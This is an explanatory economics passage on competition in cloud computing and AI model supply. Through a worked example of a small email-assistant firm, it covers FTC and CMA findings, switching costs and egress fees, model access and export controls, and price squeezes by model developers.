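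In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The report examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using documents that the FTC had ordered the five companies to supply. The three cloud providers had invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships.

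According to FTC staff, the cloud providers received a share of the AI developers' revenue or profits, and some gained rights to be consulted, to exercise a degree of control or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The partners also shared chips, staff and technical information that other companies couldn't get.

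The staff thought the partnerships could harm competition by leaving other AI start-ups short of computing power and engineers, making it expensive for the developers to switch cloud providers, or giving the providers sensitive information about developers that compete with them. The staff didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law, and they had little evidence on whether these harms had happened.

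Since then the partnerships have become less exclusive. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Azure was to keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's API into the 2030s, according to Clouded Judgement's *Cloud Giants Report Q3* (2025). That exclusivity ended years early, in 2026. GeekWire reported that one day later OpenAI's models became available on Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to many developers' models.

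The change helps the email firm modestly. A business that already runs on AWS can now use OpenAI's models without opening an account with another supplier, and can pay one bill. It doesn't pay less, because AWS charges the same price as OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra. The benefit is larger for a company that has committed to spending a certain amount with AWS, if its contract now lets it count its use of the models towards that amount.

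The FTC staff's concern that developers would get stuck with one provider now looks less serious for the largest ones, which rent from several. Their concern that other start-ups would go short of computing power looks more serious than it did in January 2025, because a handful of developers now buy it on a scale nobody else can match, and providers plan their data centres around those orders. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Providers don't publish the requests they turn down, so it would be hard to prove that a particular start-up went without because of those contracts.

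### Who gets the strongest models first

A company can also have plenty of computing power but no access to the best model. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the independent tester Artificial Analysis's ranking, nine points above the previous version, but only selected users could use it. Google Cloud also gives some consultancies early access to its models, so they can build products and train staff before the general release.

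Developers have good reasons to release a model in stages. A strong model may help people write malicious software or do other harm, and starting with a small group of known users lets the developer find problems while it can still fix them quietly. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, first to a group of large technology and security companies so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The developer may also not have enough GPUs to serve everyone at launch, and most customers would be better off waiting a few weeks than paying for a service that constantly fails.

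These reasons all push the developer toward large companies, though none requires it to choose them. A bank or consultancy is easier to trust because it has a security team, a signed contract and a reputation to lose. It also gives more useful feedback than an unknown individual customer and may buy a great deal later. A developer that chose early users purely for safety might pick almost the same companies as one trying to win business.

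The value of a head start depends on the product. Suppose a rival of the email firm gets a better model two months early, and 50 of the firm's 1,000 users switch to the rival. The firm loses $2,500 a month in revenue but saves $825 in model use and card fees, so it is $1,675 a month worse off for as long as those users stay away. But most shop owners wouldn't leave over slightly better replies about parcels. A company that sells a coding agent could lose far more, because its customers test every new model the day it appears.

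Jassy expects this kind of advantage to shrink. He told investors in October that within two or three years, six to eight models may be able to handle at least 95% of the work customers want done. His company sells many developers' models side by side, so the prediction also promotes its business. The remaining 5% may include the work customers pay most for.

### Downloading a model instead

A business can avoid both the waiting list and the developer's limits by running an open-weight model. The best ones in late 2026 are Chinese and perform about as well as the strongest closed models did some months earlier. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year; a year later, its estimate was about three months on average. A lag of a few months matters little for sorting and answering email, but it can matter a lot to a company selling help with the hardest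 programming or research.

A firm that downloads an open model for free still has to pay for the machine that runs it. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers set during training, takes up 500 gigabytes when stored at half a byte per parameter. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least seven of them, and providers usually rent them in groups of eight. At $2.74 an hour each, eight H100s cost about $16,000 a month. At the advertised $3.53, they cost $20,600. The email firm pays $15,000 for its current model, so switching to a very large open model would cost more, even before it paid anyone to run the server.

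The $6,000 server that would have saved the firm $9,000 a month is roughly three H100s. A smaller model would make sense if its replies were good enough, but running one on a rented GPU would save the firm nothing at this volume. Even one of Sarı's oldest GPUs, at $1.06 an hour, costs $774 a month, slightly more than the $750 the firm would pay Anthropic to run all its emails through Claude Haiku 5.5.

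A firm can also pay a hosting company by the token to run an open-weight model, so it doesn't need its own GPUs. Many hosts offer the same models, so none of them can charge much more than the others. But according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*, start-ups that lease computing power from cloud firms and resell it are struggling to find enough, and some have begun to buy chips. A GPU shortage therefore also limits access to open-weight models through these hosts.

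Most businesses that download a model still need a cloud. The exceptions are firms with heavy, steady use that can keep their own machines busy, organisations that already run server rooms (such as hospitals and banks), and products whose model is small enough to run on the customer's own laptop or phone. For other businesses, open-weight models help mainly by giving them an alternative to switch to. Marciniak reaches a similar conclusion about the whole industry, that open models and rented capacity lower some barriers but leave firms dependent on advanced chips, large clouds and the platforms that reach customers.

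### Where a firm is and who owns it

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15%. A small firm elsewhere can usually rent American machines over the internet, and the extra fraction of a second of delay hardly matters for tasks such as answering email. Renting abroad is harder when the firm's customers or regulator want the data to stay in their own country.

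Local capacity depends heavily on electricity. Marciniak describes how data centres strain the supply where they cluster. In Ireland, data centres used 5% of the country's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, and contracts already signed could take that to 31% by 2034. The regulator now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage that matches their demand. In 2022, some housing developers in parts of west London were told they might wait until 2037 for an electricity connection, partly because of data centres. Providers can't quickly add GPUs in such places, so customers who need them there may pay more. AWS charges 10% more to keep GPT-6 Astra's processing in one region. If that surcharge applied to the email firm's model, it would add $1,500 a month to the firm's costs and cut its margin to 49%.

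Some firms can't rent the leading American models at all. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and China is on neither. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported countries. If the email firm's founders in London sold 51% of it to a Chinese company, the firm would have to replace Claude. Anthropic gave national security as its main reason. The rule also shuts out ordinary businesses that pose no obvious risk, which will probably turn to Chinese models.

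Since October 2022, US export controls have required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and the government has changed the details repeatedly. The Biden administration's final rule, in January 2025, would have limited sales to most other countries as well, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. A start-up in Brazil or India therefore saw its expected access to chips tighten and then loosen within a few months. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

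In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export restrictions, covering 23 AI technologies. The draft would apply to the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not to foreign customers' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would exempt technology that is already public and give open-source exports a simpler licence. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

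Under these rules, the email firm could keep calling a Chinese model's API and keep any open-weight model it had already downloaded, but it might not get the next version. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, a licensing delay in Beijing could leave businesses that run their own models with an ageing one. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

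### What happens if model prices rise by half

Scarcity could simply mean higher prices for the email firm. If model prices rose 50% and the firm changed nothing, its margin would fall to 37%. The last column assumes that the firm responds by sending the simplest 40% of its emails to Claude Haiku 5.5, whose price has also risen 50%.

| | Today | Prices up 50% | Prices up 50%, simple emails on Haiku |
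|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Model use | $15,000 | $22,500 | $13,950 |
| Other suppliers | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Left over | $26,000 | $18,500 | $27,050 |
| Margin | 52% | 37% | 54% |

The firm ends up slightly better off, but only because it had been wasting money. If it had already been using Haiku for simple emails, it would have been keeping $31,700 a month, and the price rise would have cost it $4,650. Well-run firms have fewer easy savings left to offset a price rise. Passing the increase on to customers would be harder. To keep $26,000, the firm would have to charge about $57.73 per user instead of $50, and rivals using another model might not raise their prices.

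A 50% rise would run against past price trends. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on six tests. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of about 50. Anthropic's 20% price cut on its top model was much smaller, but it came in a year when GPUs were scarce.

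The latest monthly figures show the same pattern. Paid use of large models rose 79% from October to November 2026 while the average price per token fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). This average is weighted by use, so it can fall without any developer changing a price. If customers split their tokens evenly between a $10 model and a $1 model, the average is $5.50. If they use the expensive model for only one token in five, the average drops to $2.80, but a firm that has to stay on the expensive model saves nothing.

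A lower price for a given quality also doesn't guarantee a lower bill. The bill is the number of emails times the tokens per email times the price per token. If the price per token halves but the assistant uses three times as many tokens because it starts checking each reply several times, the bill rises by 50%, as in the table. Customers' expectations also rise, because shop owners compare the assistant with rivals' current products, which will use the latest models.

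When model prices fall, competition may pass the savings on to the shops. If the email firm's model bill halved to $7,500, it would keep $33,500 a month, a margin of 67%. But its rivals would get the same cut from the same suppliers, and if they forced it to lower its price from $50 to $40, it would keep $23,800, less than the $26,000 it keeps today.

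## What it costs to change provider

The email firm can escape a high price only by moving to a cheaper supplier or convincing its current supplier that it might. Its switching cost is everything it would have to spend or give up to move, most of which does not appear on any price list.

Suppose another cloud provider offers to host the firm's product for $3,500 a month, 30% less than the $5,000 the firm pays now. In this invented case, moving would cost $45,000, and a month of an engineer's work costs $10,000, as before.

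| Part of the move | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rewriting software that uses the old provider's own services (two months) | $20,000 |
| Learning and testing the new system (half a month) | $5,000 |
| Paying the new provider while the old system still runs (two months) | $7,000 |
| Spending promised to the old provider but not yet used | $8,000 |
| Egress fees | $5,000 |
| Total | $45,000 |

How much code a firm must rewrite to change provider depends on which services it uses. A program that runs on a plain rented server with an open-source database needs few changes, because every large provider offers both. Services that a provider designed itself can be harder to replace. *Dynamic Competition in the Cloud* (Biglaiser, Crémer and colleagues, 2026) gives Amazon's DynamoDB and Google's BigQuery as examples of databases that aren't directly compatible with rival services. Using one can still save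 money overall. If it saves an engineer one day a month, worth about $500, it saves $18,000 over three years. That is more than the cost of a later move would rise if the database added $15,000 to it.

The engineer also has to learn the new provider's tools. The French cloud company OVHcloud told the CMA that technical barriers are the most important obstacle to switching because overcoming them takes so many resources (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). OVHcloud has an interest in saying so, since it wants its larger rivals' customers, but cloud customers gave researchers working for the CMA similar accounts. They said that moves were slower and more complex than their IT teams had expected and took staff away from their main work, according to the technology news site DIGIT. If the email firm's rewriting took four months instead of two,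 the move would cost $65,000.

The firm has to run both systems during the move because new emails arrive while the engineer copies the old ones. It can turn the old system off once the new one has the full history and has handled real traffic without trouble.

The $8,000 comes from a committed-spend discount. The firm promised the old provider $60,000 over a year in return for a lower price, and it owes whatever part of that it hasn't spent. Unlike the other costs, this one shrinks if the firm waits. Staying another seven weeks would use up the commitment and cost only about $2,400 in delayed savings.

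Egress fees are charges for moving data out of a provider's systems; moving data in is usually free. An industry source in Data Center Dynamics' *The slow burn of data egress fees* puts a typical price for sending stored data out to the internet at about seven cents a gigabyte. At that price, $5,000 pays for moving 71 terabytes. If each email and its reply took up 100 kilobytes, the firm would need almost 60 years to collect that much. The $5,000 figure is therefore pessimistic for a business that stores mostly text, but it would suit one that keeps video or years of call recordings.

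### When a move pays

The break-even rule is simple:

months to break even = cost of moving ÷ monthly saving

Saving $1,500 a month, the email firm would recover its $45,000 switching cost in 30 months. If the old provider waived the egress fees, the cost would fall to $40,000 and the firm would recover it in about 27 months. Halving the engineering work instead would save $12,500 and shorten the period to about 22 months. Free egress therefore helps less than its prominence in policy debates suggests, at least for a firm like this one.

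Thirty months is a long time for a start-up to wait to recover the cost of moving. The firm might close before then, either provider might change its prices, and the engineer could spend those two and a half months on work that brings in customers. Larger firms may find moving easier to justify. If the firm's hosting bill were ten times as big, it would save $15,000 a month. If its engineering work still cost $25,000 and the other costs grew tenfold, moving would cost $225,000 and pay for itself after 15 months. But larger firms usually have more software to rewrite, which raises the cost and lengthens the payback period.

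The same arithmetic explains why customers put up with modest price rises. If the old provider raised its price by 10% and a rival offered the original price, moving would save $500 a month and take 90 months to pay for itself. In a survey that Japan's competition authority published in 2022, cloud customers generally said they wouldn't change provider if prices rose by 5% to 10%.

### Cheap offers first, higher prices later

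A customer that would lose $45,000 by leaving is worth up to $45,000 more to its provider, so competing providers should be willing to pay up front to win such customers. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, when Paul Klemperer worked out much of the theory of switching costs.

Suppose several providers could each host the email firm for $3,500 a month, including a normal profit, which comes to $126,000 over three years. After the first three years, the firm's provider can charge up to $171,000 for the next three, because leaving would cost the firm $45,000. Providers can foresee this, so they compete for the firm by cutting the price of the first three years to $81,000. Ignoring interest, the firm pays $252,000 over six years, the same as it would have paid with no switching cost.

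In the ideal case, providers compete for new customers by offering early discounts that fully offset the cost of being locked in later. Cloud credits are the most familiar of these discounts, but founders without an investor get very few credits and face the same prices afterwards.

Start-ups that fail in the first period benefit from the cheap offer without paying for it later, so the survivors cover its cost. That may be fair to founders who don't yet know whether their company will survive. It works less well for founders who can't foresee the second period, perhaps because they don't know which of the provider's services they will come to rely on.

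Some rivals may also be unable to afford the early losses. The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) accepted that cloud credits could hurt small providers that can't match them, but found that the credits weren't harming competition at the time.

Full repayment would still leave some waste, because customers' needs change and switching costs keep some with a provider that no longer suits them. Biglaiser and colleagues study this with a model of two providers at opposite ends of a line. Customers are spread along the line, and the further a customer is from a provider, the worse that provider suits it. In the second period, every customer gets a new position. A customer that switches pays its old provider an egress fee and bears its own cost of moving, s, while the old provider spends k transferring the data.

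If c is the cost of serving a customer, τ is the cost to a customer of the worst possible match, and both periods count equally, each provider ends up setting

first price = c + τ − (2/9)(τ − k − s)

second price = c + τ + (1/3)(τ − k − s)

egress fee = (2τ + k − 2s)/3

With no fees and no costs of moving, both prices would be c + τ. The table shows an example with illustrative values of c = $20, τ = $12, k = $1 and s = $2. The last two columns use the paper's formulas for a capped fee.

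| | No limit on the fee | Fee capped at the provider's cost | Fee banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress fee | $7.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
| First price | $30.00 | $30.50 | $31.17 |
| Second price | $35.00 | $32.00 | $31.50 |
| Customers who switch | 12.5% | 37.5% | 41.7% |

With no limit on transfer fees, providers charge seven times what a transfer costs them. Only one customer in eight switches, though three in eight should when everyone's costs are counted. A cap raises the initial price slightly and lowers the later price a lot, so customers gain and providers lose. A ban on the fees leads to slightly too much switching, because customers ignore the $1 that their old provider spends on the transfer. Customers as a group are still best off under the ban in this example, and would prefer a small fee only if the provider's transfer cost were more than three and a half times their own cost of moving.

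Providers may respond to a cap by making it harder to leave in other ways, for example by steering customers towards tools that work only on their own cloud. Biglaiser and colleagues find that this is profitable when moving is already difficult or when the cap is high. In the example, a provider would gain from it under a cap of $5 but not under a cap of $1. If customers' own cost of moving were $6 instead of $2, the provider would gain under any cap.

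A cap on switching fees also has no effect if providers can set the prices for both periods in one long contract. A provider forced to cut its switching fee by $1 could raise its first-period price by $1 and lower its second-period price by $1. Customers would make the same choices and pay the same in total. Multi-year committed-spend deals are probably the closest real equivalent.

The model leaves out a lot by assuming that its two providers are identical, that no newcomer can enter, and that customers can't use both at once. Microsoft gave a grant to the Toulouse School of Economics partnership that supported the work. The finding that fees harm customers goes against Microsoft's interests, so the funding is more of a reason to be careful with the warnings about strict caps than with that finding.

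### What the CMA found

The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud provider in a year. This alone doesn't prove lock-in. Some customers told the CMA that they had never considered leaving because they were satisfied or had only recently arrived. A customer can also keep its old work where it is and give new work to a second provider, which would put pressure on the first without counting as a switch. The CMA reasons in *Appendix I* that providers try harder to match their rivals when customers can move all or part of their work.

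The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that using several clouds didn't help most customers much. This was more common than switching provider, but still unusual among small and medium-sized customers. Large customers did it more often but generally kept most of their spending with one main provider. The CMA concluded that commercial and technical barriers lock customers into their first choice of provider, and that many customers think moving costs more than it is worth. The technical barriers include differences in features and interfaces, delays when data travels between clouds, and staff skills that don't transfer.

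Committed-spend discounts are widespread and influence where customers put their work. But the CMA found that rivals could profitably compete against them, so in their current form they don't harm competition.

The CMA also estimated the egress fees that customers would pay to leave. It couldn't rely on what they had paid, because customers deterred by a high fee don't pay it. In *Appendix M*, it multiplied the amount of data that UK customers of the three largest cloud providers stored by the list price for moving it all out once, then divided the result by each customer's annual spending. The average customer would pay less than 5% of its annual spending each year if it spread the fee over a typical three-year contract, and might pay up to 10% in a single year. The smallest customers would pay the highest percentages.

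The email firm's hypothetical $5,000 is about 8% of its $60,000 annual hosting bill, near the top of that range. The estimates may be too high because they leave out negotiated discounts, which mostly go to large customers. They may also be too low because they assume that a customer moves its data only once, and a customer running two systems during a move may have to move it more than once.

Customers disagreed about how much egress fees mattered, and many ranked them low. In the CMA's *Appendix O*, one customer said the fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill and that the main burden of switching was time and effort. Another, which was moving from Google to AWS, said the fees affected which data it took along. A third said that running two connected clouds would cost it ten times as much in fees as switching once, because the data would have to move continually. In an earlier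 survey for the UK communications regulator, Ofcom, 78% of respondents wanted egress fees reduced or removed, but only 6% called them the biggest obstacle to switching.

The Toulouse School of Economics paper *Into the cloud* describes egress fees as a very small share of cloud users' total costs. They can still matter a great deal to a business that stores huge amounts of data or sends data between two clouds every day.

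Nearly all of this evidence comes from cloud customers in general, and the CMA interviewed large ones. But some customers expected AI to make egress fees more important because it would increase the data they handle.

### How Microsoft and AWS replied

Microsoft said the CMA's decision "misses the mark again" and that the cloud industry had "never been so dynamic and competitive", according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. It also complained that the recommendations didn't cover Google, one of the fastest-growing providers. AWS said the CMA had ignored clear evidence of strong competition in IT services, and that intervention would make the UK a global outlier.

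Both companies had also objected in detail to the fee estimates. They argued that the CMA should give more weight to customers that spend more, which would have lowered the averages. Their argument has some merit for judging competition over total spending, but the CMA's unweighted average is a better guide to what a three-person firm would face, because an average weighted by spending would mostly describe large companies.

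The providers also pointed out that they had stopped charging customers who leave. Google, AWS and Microsoft all introduced free switching programmes in early 2024, ahead of EU limits on these charges. The CMA's *Appendix N* describes the programmes' conditions at the time of its investigation. Customers generally had 60 days to finish switching. Microsoft covered only complete exits and paid the credit after the customer had cancelled all its subscriptions. AWS based its credit on the amount of data stored, so a customer that had to copy some data twice might not get enough. One customer the CMA interviewed was paying standard fees to move to another provider, apparently without using the free programme.

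Since then, AWS and Microsoft have extended the period to 180 days for UK customers and included those leaving only one service, according to the CMA's *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026). For most firms that move once, the fee is now a much smaller problem than the engineering work, which the CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce "at least to a degree". If an agent halved the email firm's rewriting, the move would pay for itself after about 23 months, a bigger improvement than free egress. But someone still has to check the new system before customers depend on it. That work probably won't shrink as fast, because Demirer and colleagues found that AI speeds up writing code much more than releasing it.

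### Changing models

Changing the model is much easier than changing the cloud. The email firm's program sends the model everything it needs with each request, so the firm has no stored data to move. An engineer changes the address, the account key and the format of the messages, which might take a day or two. Most of the work is rewriting the instructions for the new model and checking its replies.

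Suppose the rewriting takes two weeks and costs $5,000, and checking sample replies costs another $2,000. If a rival model did the job equally well for 30% less, the firm would save $4,500 a month and recover the $7,000 in about seven weeks. The percentage saving is the same as for hosting, but the bill is three times as large and the move costs less than a sixth as much.

Even so, most companies seem to stay with their model developer. When the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025, 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had made no change. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, its respondents were mostly at larger companies than the email firm, and the survey is more than a year old in a fast-changing market. Still, 11% is more than ten times the rate at which the CMA found cloud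 customers switching, though the two groups aren't directly comparable.

Low switching costs don't guarantee much switching, because a customer also needs a reason to move. GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost the same per token, so if their replies are equally good and use similar numbers of tokens, switching saves nothing each month and even a cheap move never pays for itself. We would also expect this if rivals already match each other's prices to keep their customers. We can't tell from the 11% which explanation is right.

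Many companies use several models at once. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Some do this because different models suit different tasks. The email firm, for example, sends simple questions to Claude Haiku 5.5. Using several models also makes a later move cheaper, because the company has already written instructions for the second model and checked its replies. But if the email firm kept a rival's model ready as a spare by repeating its $2,000 check every three months, it would spend $8,000 a year, a little over 4% of its model bill.

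### New ties to a model developer

Switching is easy only if the firm keeps its data and instructions on its own systems, and model developers increasingly offer to store more of them. They can store the history of each conversation so that the customer doesn't have to send it again, or keep a customer's documents and search them when a question arrives. The email firm might use this to remember every shop's past replies. That would save some programming, but before changing provider the firm would have to export the history and build its own way of searching it.

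Fine-tuned models are harder to move. A firm can move a fine-tuned open-weight model to any host with suitable GPUs, but it can't move a closed one from one developer to another. It can still reuse its training examples if it kept them.

Agents may tie a firm to its provider more strongly than other uses of AI do. An agent takes many steps on its own, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund and writing to the customer, and it may rely on tools that the model developer runs, such as web search or code execution. If a new model handles one step slightly differently, later steps can fail, so the firm has to test whole tasks and not just single replies. Some executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey said agents had made it harder to change models because their firms had tuned instructions and safeguards to one model.

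If storage and agent tools added $30,000 of rebuilding and testing, the email firm's $7,000 move would cost $37,000 and take about eight months to pay for itself instead of seven weeks. The $30,000 is invented, and there seems to be little published data on how much these ties add to the cost of moving.

Shared standards could reduce some of the ties to a provider. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and A2A is a similar format for connecting agents to each other. AWS and Microsoft have begun to support both formats in their cloud services, and the CMA thinks this may in time make it easier to connect applications across clouds or switch clouds. If the email firm connects its order lookup through MCP, a rival model that supports the protocol can use the same connection, though the firm would still have to check that the new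 model uses the lookup sensibly.

A firm can compare suppliers most cheaply when a developer retires the model the firm uses, because it then has to rewrite its instructions and check the new model's replies anyway. Testing a rival's model alongside the developer's replacement would add about $7,000 of work, but the firm would save a similar amount on the replacement if it chose the rival early enough.

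## When a supplier competes with its own customers

Being able to change models cheaply protects the email firm if a developer raises its price, but does little to help if the developer starts selling its own email assistant. Shop owners can buy that assistant whichever model the firm uses.

Model developers have ordinary reasons to enter their customers' markets. Each of the firm's users pays $50, of which the developer gets $15 and the firm keeps $26 after paying all its suppliers. The developer also has no contact with the shop owners. If the firm's engineer switches the software to another model, the developer loses a thousand users, most of whom never knew they were using its model. Selling to them directly would bring the developer more of the money and give it customers who would notice if its model were replaced.

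A supplier can enter its customers' market without harming them unfairly. Foreclosure means using control of an input or channel to keep rivals from competing. It is total when the supplier refuses to sell to rivals, and partial when they can still buy but on terms that weaken them. Competition authorities usually ask whether the supplier could foreclose rivals, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether end customers would be worse off.

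### The price squeeze

Suppose the developer launches its assistant at $30 a month, and the email firm has to match that price to keep its users. Card fees fall with the price, so the firm's costs other than the model come to $8.40 per user. Suppose also that the developer spends $6 per user to run the model and has the same other costs as the firm.

| Per user, per month | Email firm | Developer |
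|---|---|---|
| Price | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| Model | $15.00 | $6.00 |
| Hosting, other services, card fees | $8.40 | $8.40 |
| Left over | $6.60 | $15.60 |

With 1,000 users, the firm now keeps $6,600 a month for three people. It would need almost 4,000 users to get back to the $26,000 it kept before. The developer earns more than twice as much per user, even if it runs its assistant no better than the firm does. The whole $9 difference is the profit it makes by selling the model to the firm.

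Competition lawyers test for a squeeze by asking whether the supplier's own product would still make money if the supplier had to pay what it charges its rivals. At $30, the developer's assistant passes with $6.60 per user to spare, although the firm might still have to close. Below $23.20, the assistant fails the test and the firm loses money on every user, while the developer stays profitable down to about $13.90. At $20, for example, the firm loses $3.10 per user and the developer makes $5.90.

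The developer could also eliminate the firm's margin at $30 by raising the firm's model bill by 44%, to $21.60 per user. But a public price increase would apply to every customer, including thousands the developer doesn't compete with, while cutting the price of the assistant hurts only the firms that sell assistants.

EU and US courts disagree about when a squeeze is illegal. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the Swedish telephone company TeliaSonera, that a dominant supplier's squeeze can break competition law by itself. In 2009 the US Supreme Court rejected such a claim against a telephone company that had no antitrust duty to sell to its rivals and whose retail prices weren't predatory.

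Whether the developer gains from driving the firm out depends on where the users go. It earns $9 a month on each user the firm keeps, $15.60 on each one who moves to its own assistant, and nothing on one who moves to an assistant that uses another developer's model. It therefore needs to win more than about 58% of the firm's users to increase its profit. Its monthly profit from those 1,000 shops, now $9,000, would fall to $6,240 if it won 40% of them and rise to $12,480 if it won 80%.

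The threshold is lower for a developer whose model many rival assistants use, because some of the departing users end up using its model through those rivals. If 30% of the users do that, the developer needs to win only about 40% directly. The email firm should therefore worry more about a developer that supplies most of its competitors than about one that supplies few.

### Access, bundling and data

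A supplier can also weaken a customer without changing its prices. It might give its own product the newest model first, process its own product's requests sooner when computing capacity is short, or keep a useful feature out of the API. Microsoft has reportedly given Copilot preference, for example, but because the shortages are real, an outsider would find it hard to tell this kind of favouritism from ordinary rationing.

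The supplier often gains much less from this than the customer loses. In the earlier example of a rival with a two-month head start, the email firm lost 50 users and $1,675 a month. If all 50 moved to the developer's $30 assistant, the developer would earn $780 a month from them instead of $450, a gain of $330.

Bundling means selling several products together for one price. Suppose a shop owner thinks the email firm's assistant is worth $60 a month to her and an office-software company's assistant is worth $40. If they cost $50 and $30, she gains $10 from either. If the office-software company then includes its assistant in a package she already pays for, she will pay at most $20 for the email firm's better assistant, because that is how much more it is worth to her than the one she has. At that price, the email firm loses $3.10 a month on her.

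A customer who gets an assistant worth $40 free with her office software is better off at first. But if rivals later stop investing, the company has less reason to improve the assistant or keep it free. The European Commission worried about this when Microsoft included Teams, its chat and meeting service, in its office suites. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026), in a letter to the CMA, quotes the Commission's view that customers "tend to centralise on one product over time" and that rivals had to limit their investment. Microsoft settled the case in 2025 by committing to change how it sells Teams, so the Commission never ruled that it had broken the law.

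Suppliers can also learn from their customers' data. Model developers generally promise not to train on what business customers send through the API, but they can hardly avoid seeing how much each customer uses. A developer could look at its fastest-growing accounts to decide which markets to enter next. The anonymous provider complains about a more direct advantage at GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Since April 2026, GitHub has trained AI models on what users of some Copilot plans type and receive, unless they opt out. The provider says competitors don't appear to get equivalent data.

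### Why integration may help customers

When two companies each add a margin, the final price can be higher than either would want. For example, using the email firm's original figures and simplifying the card fee to a flat $1.50, each user costs the firm $24. If each dollar off the price would bring in about 38 more users, the firm's most profitable price is $50, with 1,000 users.

If the developer owned the firm, an extra user would cost the combined company only $15, because it would count the model at its real cost of $6. Its most profitable price would be $45.50, with about 1,170 users. Total profit would rise from $35,000 to nearly $35,800, and each user would save $4.50 a month. Economists call this the elimination of double marginalisation. The benefit is real but modest here, and a contract could achieve something similar if the developer charged the firm a fixed monthly fee and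 sold it tokens at cost.

A supplier also has a lot to lose by frightening its other customers. If the developer drove out the email firm and won all its users, its monthly profit would rise by $6,600. If one other firm of the same size then moved to a competing developer for fear of the same treatment, the original developer would lose $9,000. This argument is stronger for models, which customers can usually leave easily, than for a cloud or office suite, which fewer of them could abandon.

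Some economists argue that a supplier with no real competitors wouldn't need to harm its customers, because it could take most of the profit by charging more for the input. That argument doesn't fit a developer whose model price is held down by competition, since it may be able to make more profit from the application. It also misses cases where the customer's product threatens the supplier's main business. For example, an assistant that works with any model makes it easier for shops to ignore which developer is behind it, so a developer may accept a loss to stop it spreading. The Commission suspected Microsoft of something similar. It thought the company's conduct with Teams had also helped protect its position in core office software.

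### What happened on earlier platforms

Amazon sells products on the same site as the independent merchants who pay it to reach shoppers. Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu, in *Competing with Complementors* (2018), recorded about 164,000 products that only independent merchants were selling on Amazon in June 2013. Ten months later, they found that Amazon had begun selling 3% of them itself. It mostly chose popular, well-reviewed products and avoided those that took merchants a lot of effort to sell.

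Zhu and Liu compared products that Amazon had started selling itself with similar ones it had not. Shipping costs fell and demand rose where Amazon entered, so shoppers benefited, but the merchants it competed with became less likely to expand on the site. A 3% risk over ten months that Amazon will start selling a merchant's product adds up to about 10% over three years, and the risk is higher for the merchant's best sellers.

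Amazon's competition with its merchants is an imperfect comparison for AI. Amazon could often order the same toaster as a merchant from the same manufacturer, whereas a model developer has to build its own email assistant and persuade shops that it works. Data use is also an issue in both the law and studies of platforms that enter their sellers' markets. The European Commission objected to Amazon using merchants' private sales figures to make its own retail decisions, and Amazon promised in 2022 to stop.

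App developers seem to react before a platform owner enters their market. Wen Wen and Feng Zhu studied this in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (2019), relying on Google's tendency to follow Apple into new kinds of app. When Apple entered a category, Android developers there had reason to expect Google next. They updated the threatened apps less and charged more for them, which looks like an attempt to earn what they could before Google came. They also moved effort to their other apps and to new ones. Since many apps did nearly the same thing, Wen and Zhu suggest that some of the work developers dropped may have been wasteful duplication.

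Another study of Android found that innovation increased after Google entered a category. Jens Foerderer and colleagues studied the 2015 launch of Google Photos by comparing photography apps with similar apps in categories Google hadn't entered. After the launch, the photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update. Google may have drawn new users to the whole category, which gave developers a reason to improve their apps. The two results are compatible if the threat of entry discourages work on an app and a successful launch brings in more customers for everyone. However, the studies covered different apps and years.

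### Does funding dry up near a giant?

Investors may avoid the "kill zone", the industry's term for areas where a large company could copy or buy a start-up. The consultancy Oliver Wyman concluded in a study for Facebook that technology companies as a whole were getting no less venture capital than other sectors. The economist Ian Hathaway replied that looking at the whole technology sector was too broad a test. He found that first venture rounds had fallen much more in internet retail, internet software and social software, the fields closest to Amazon, Google and Facebook, than in comparable industries.

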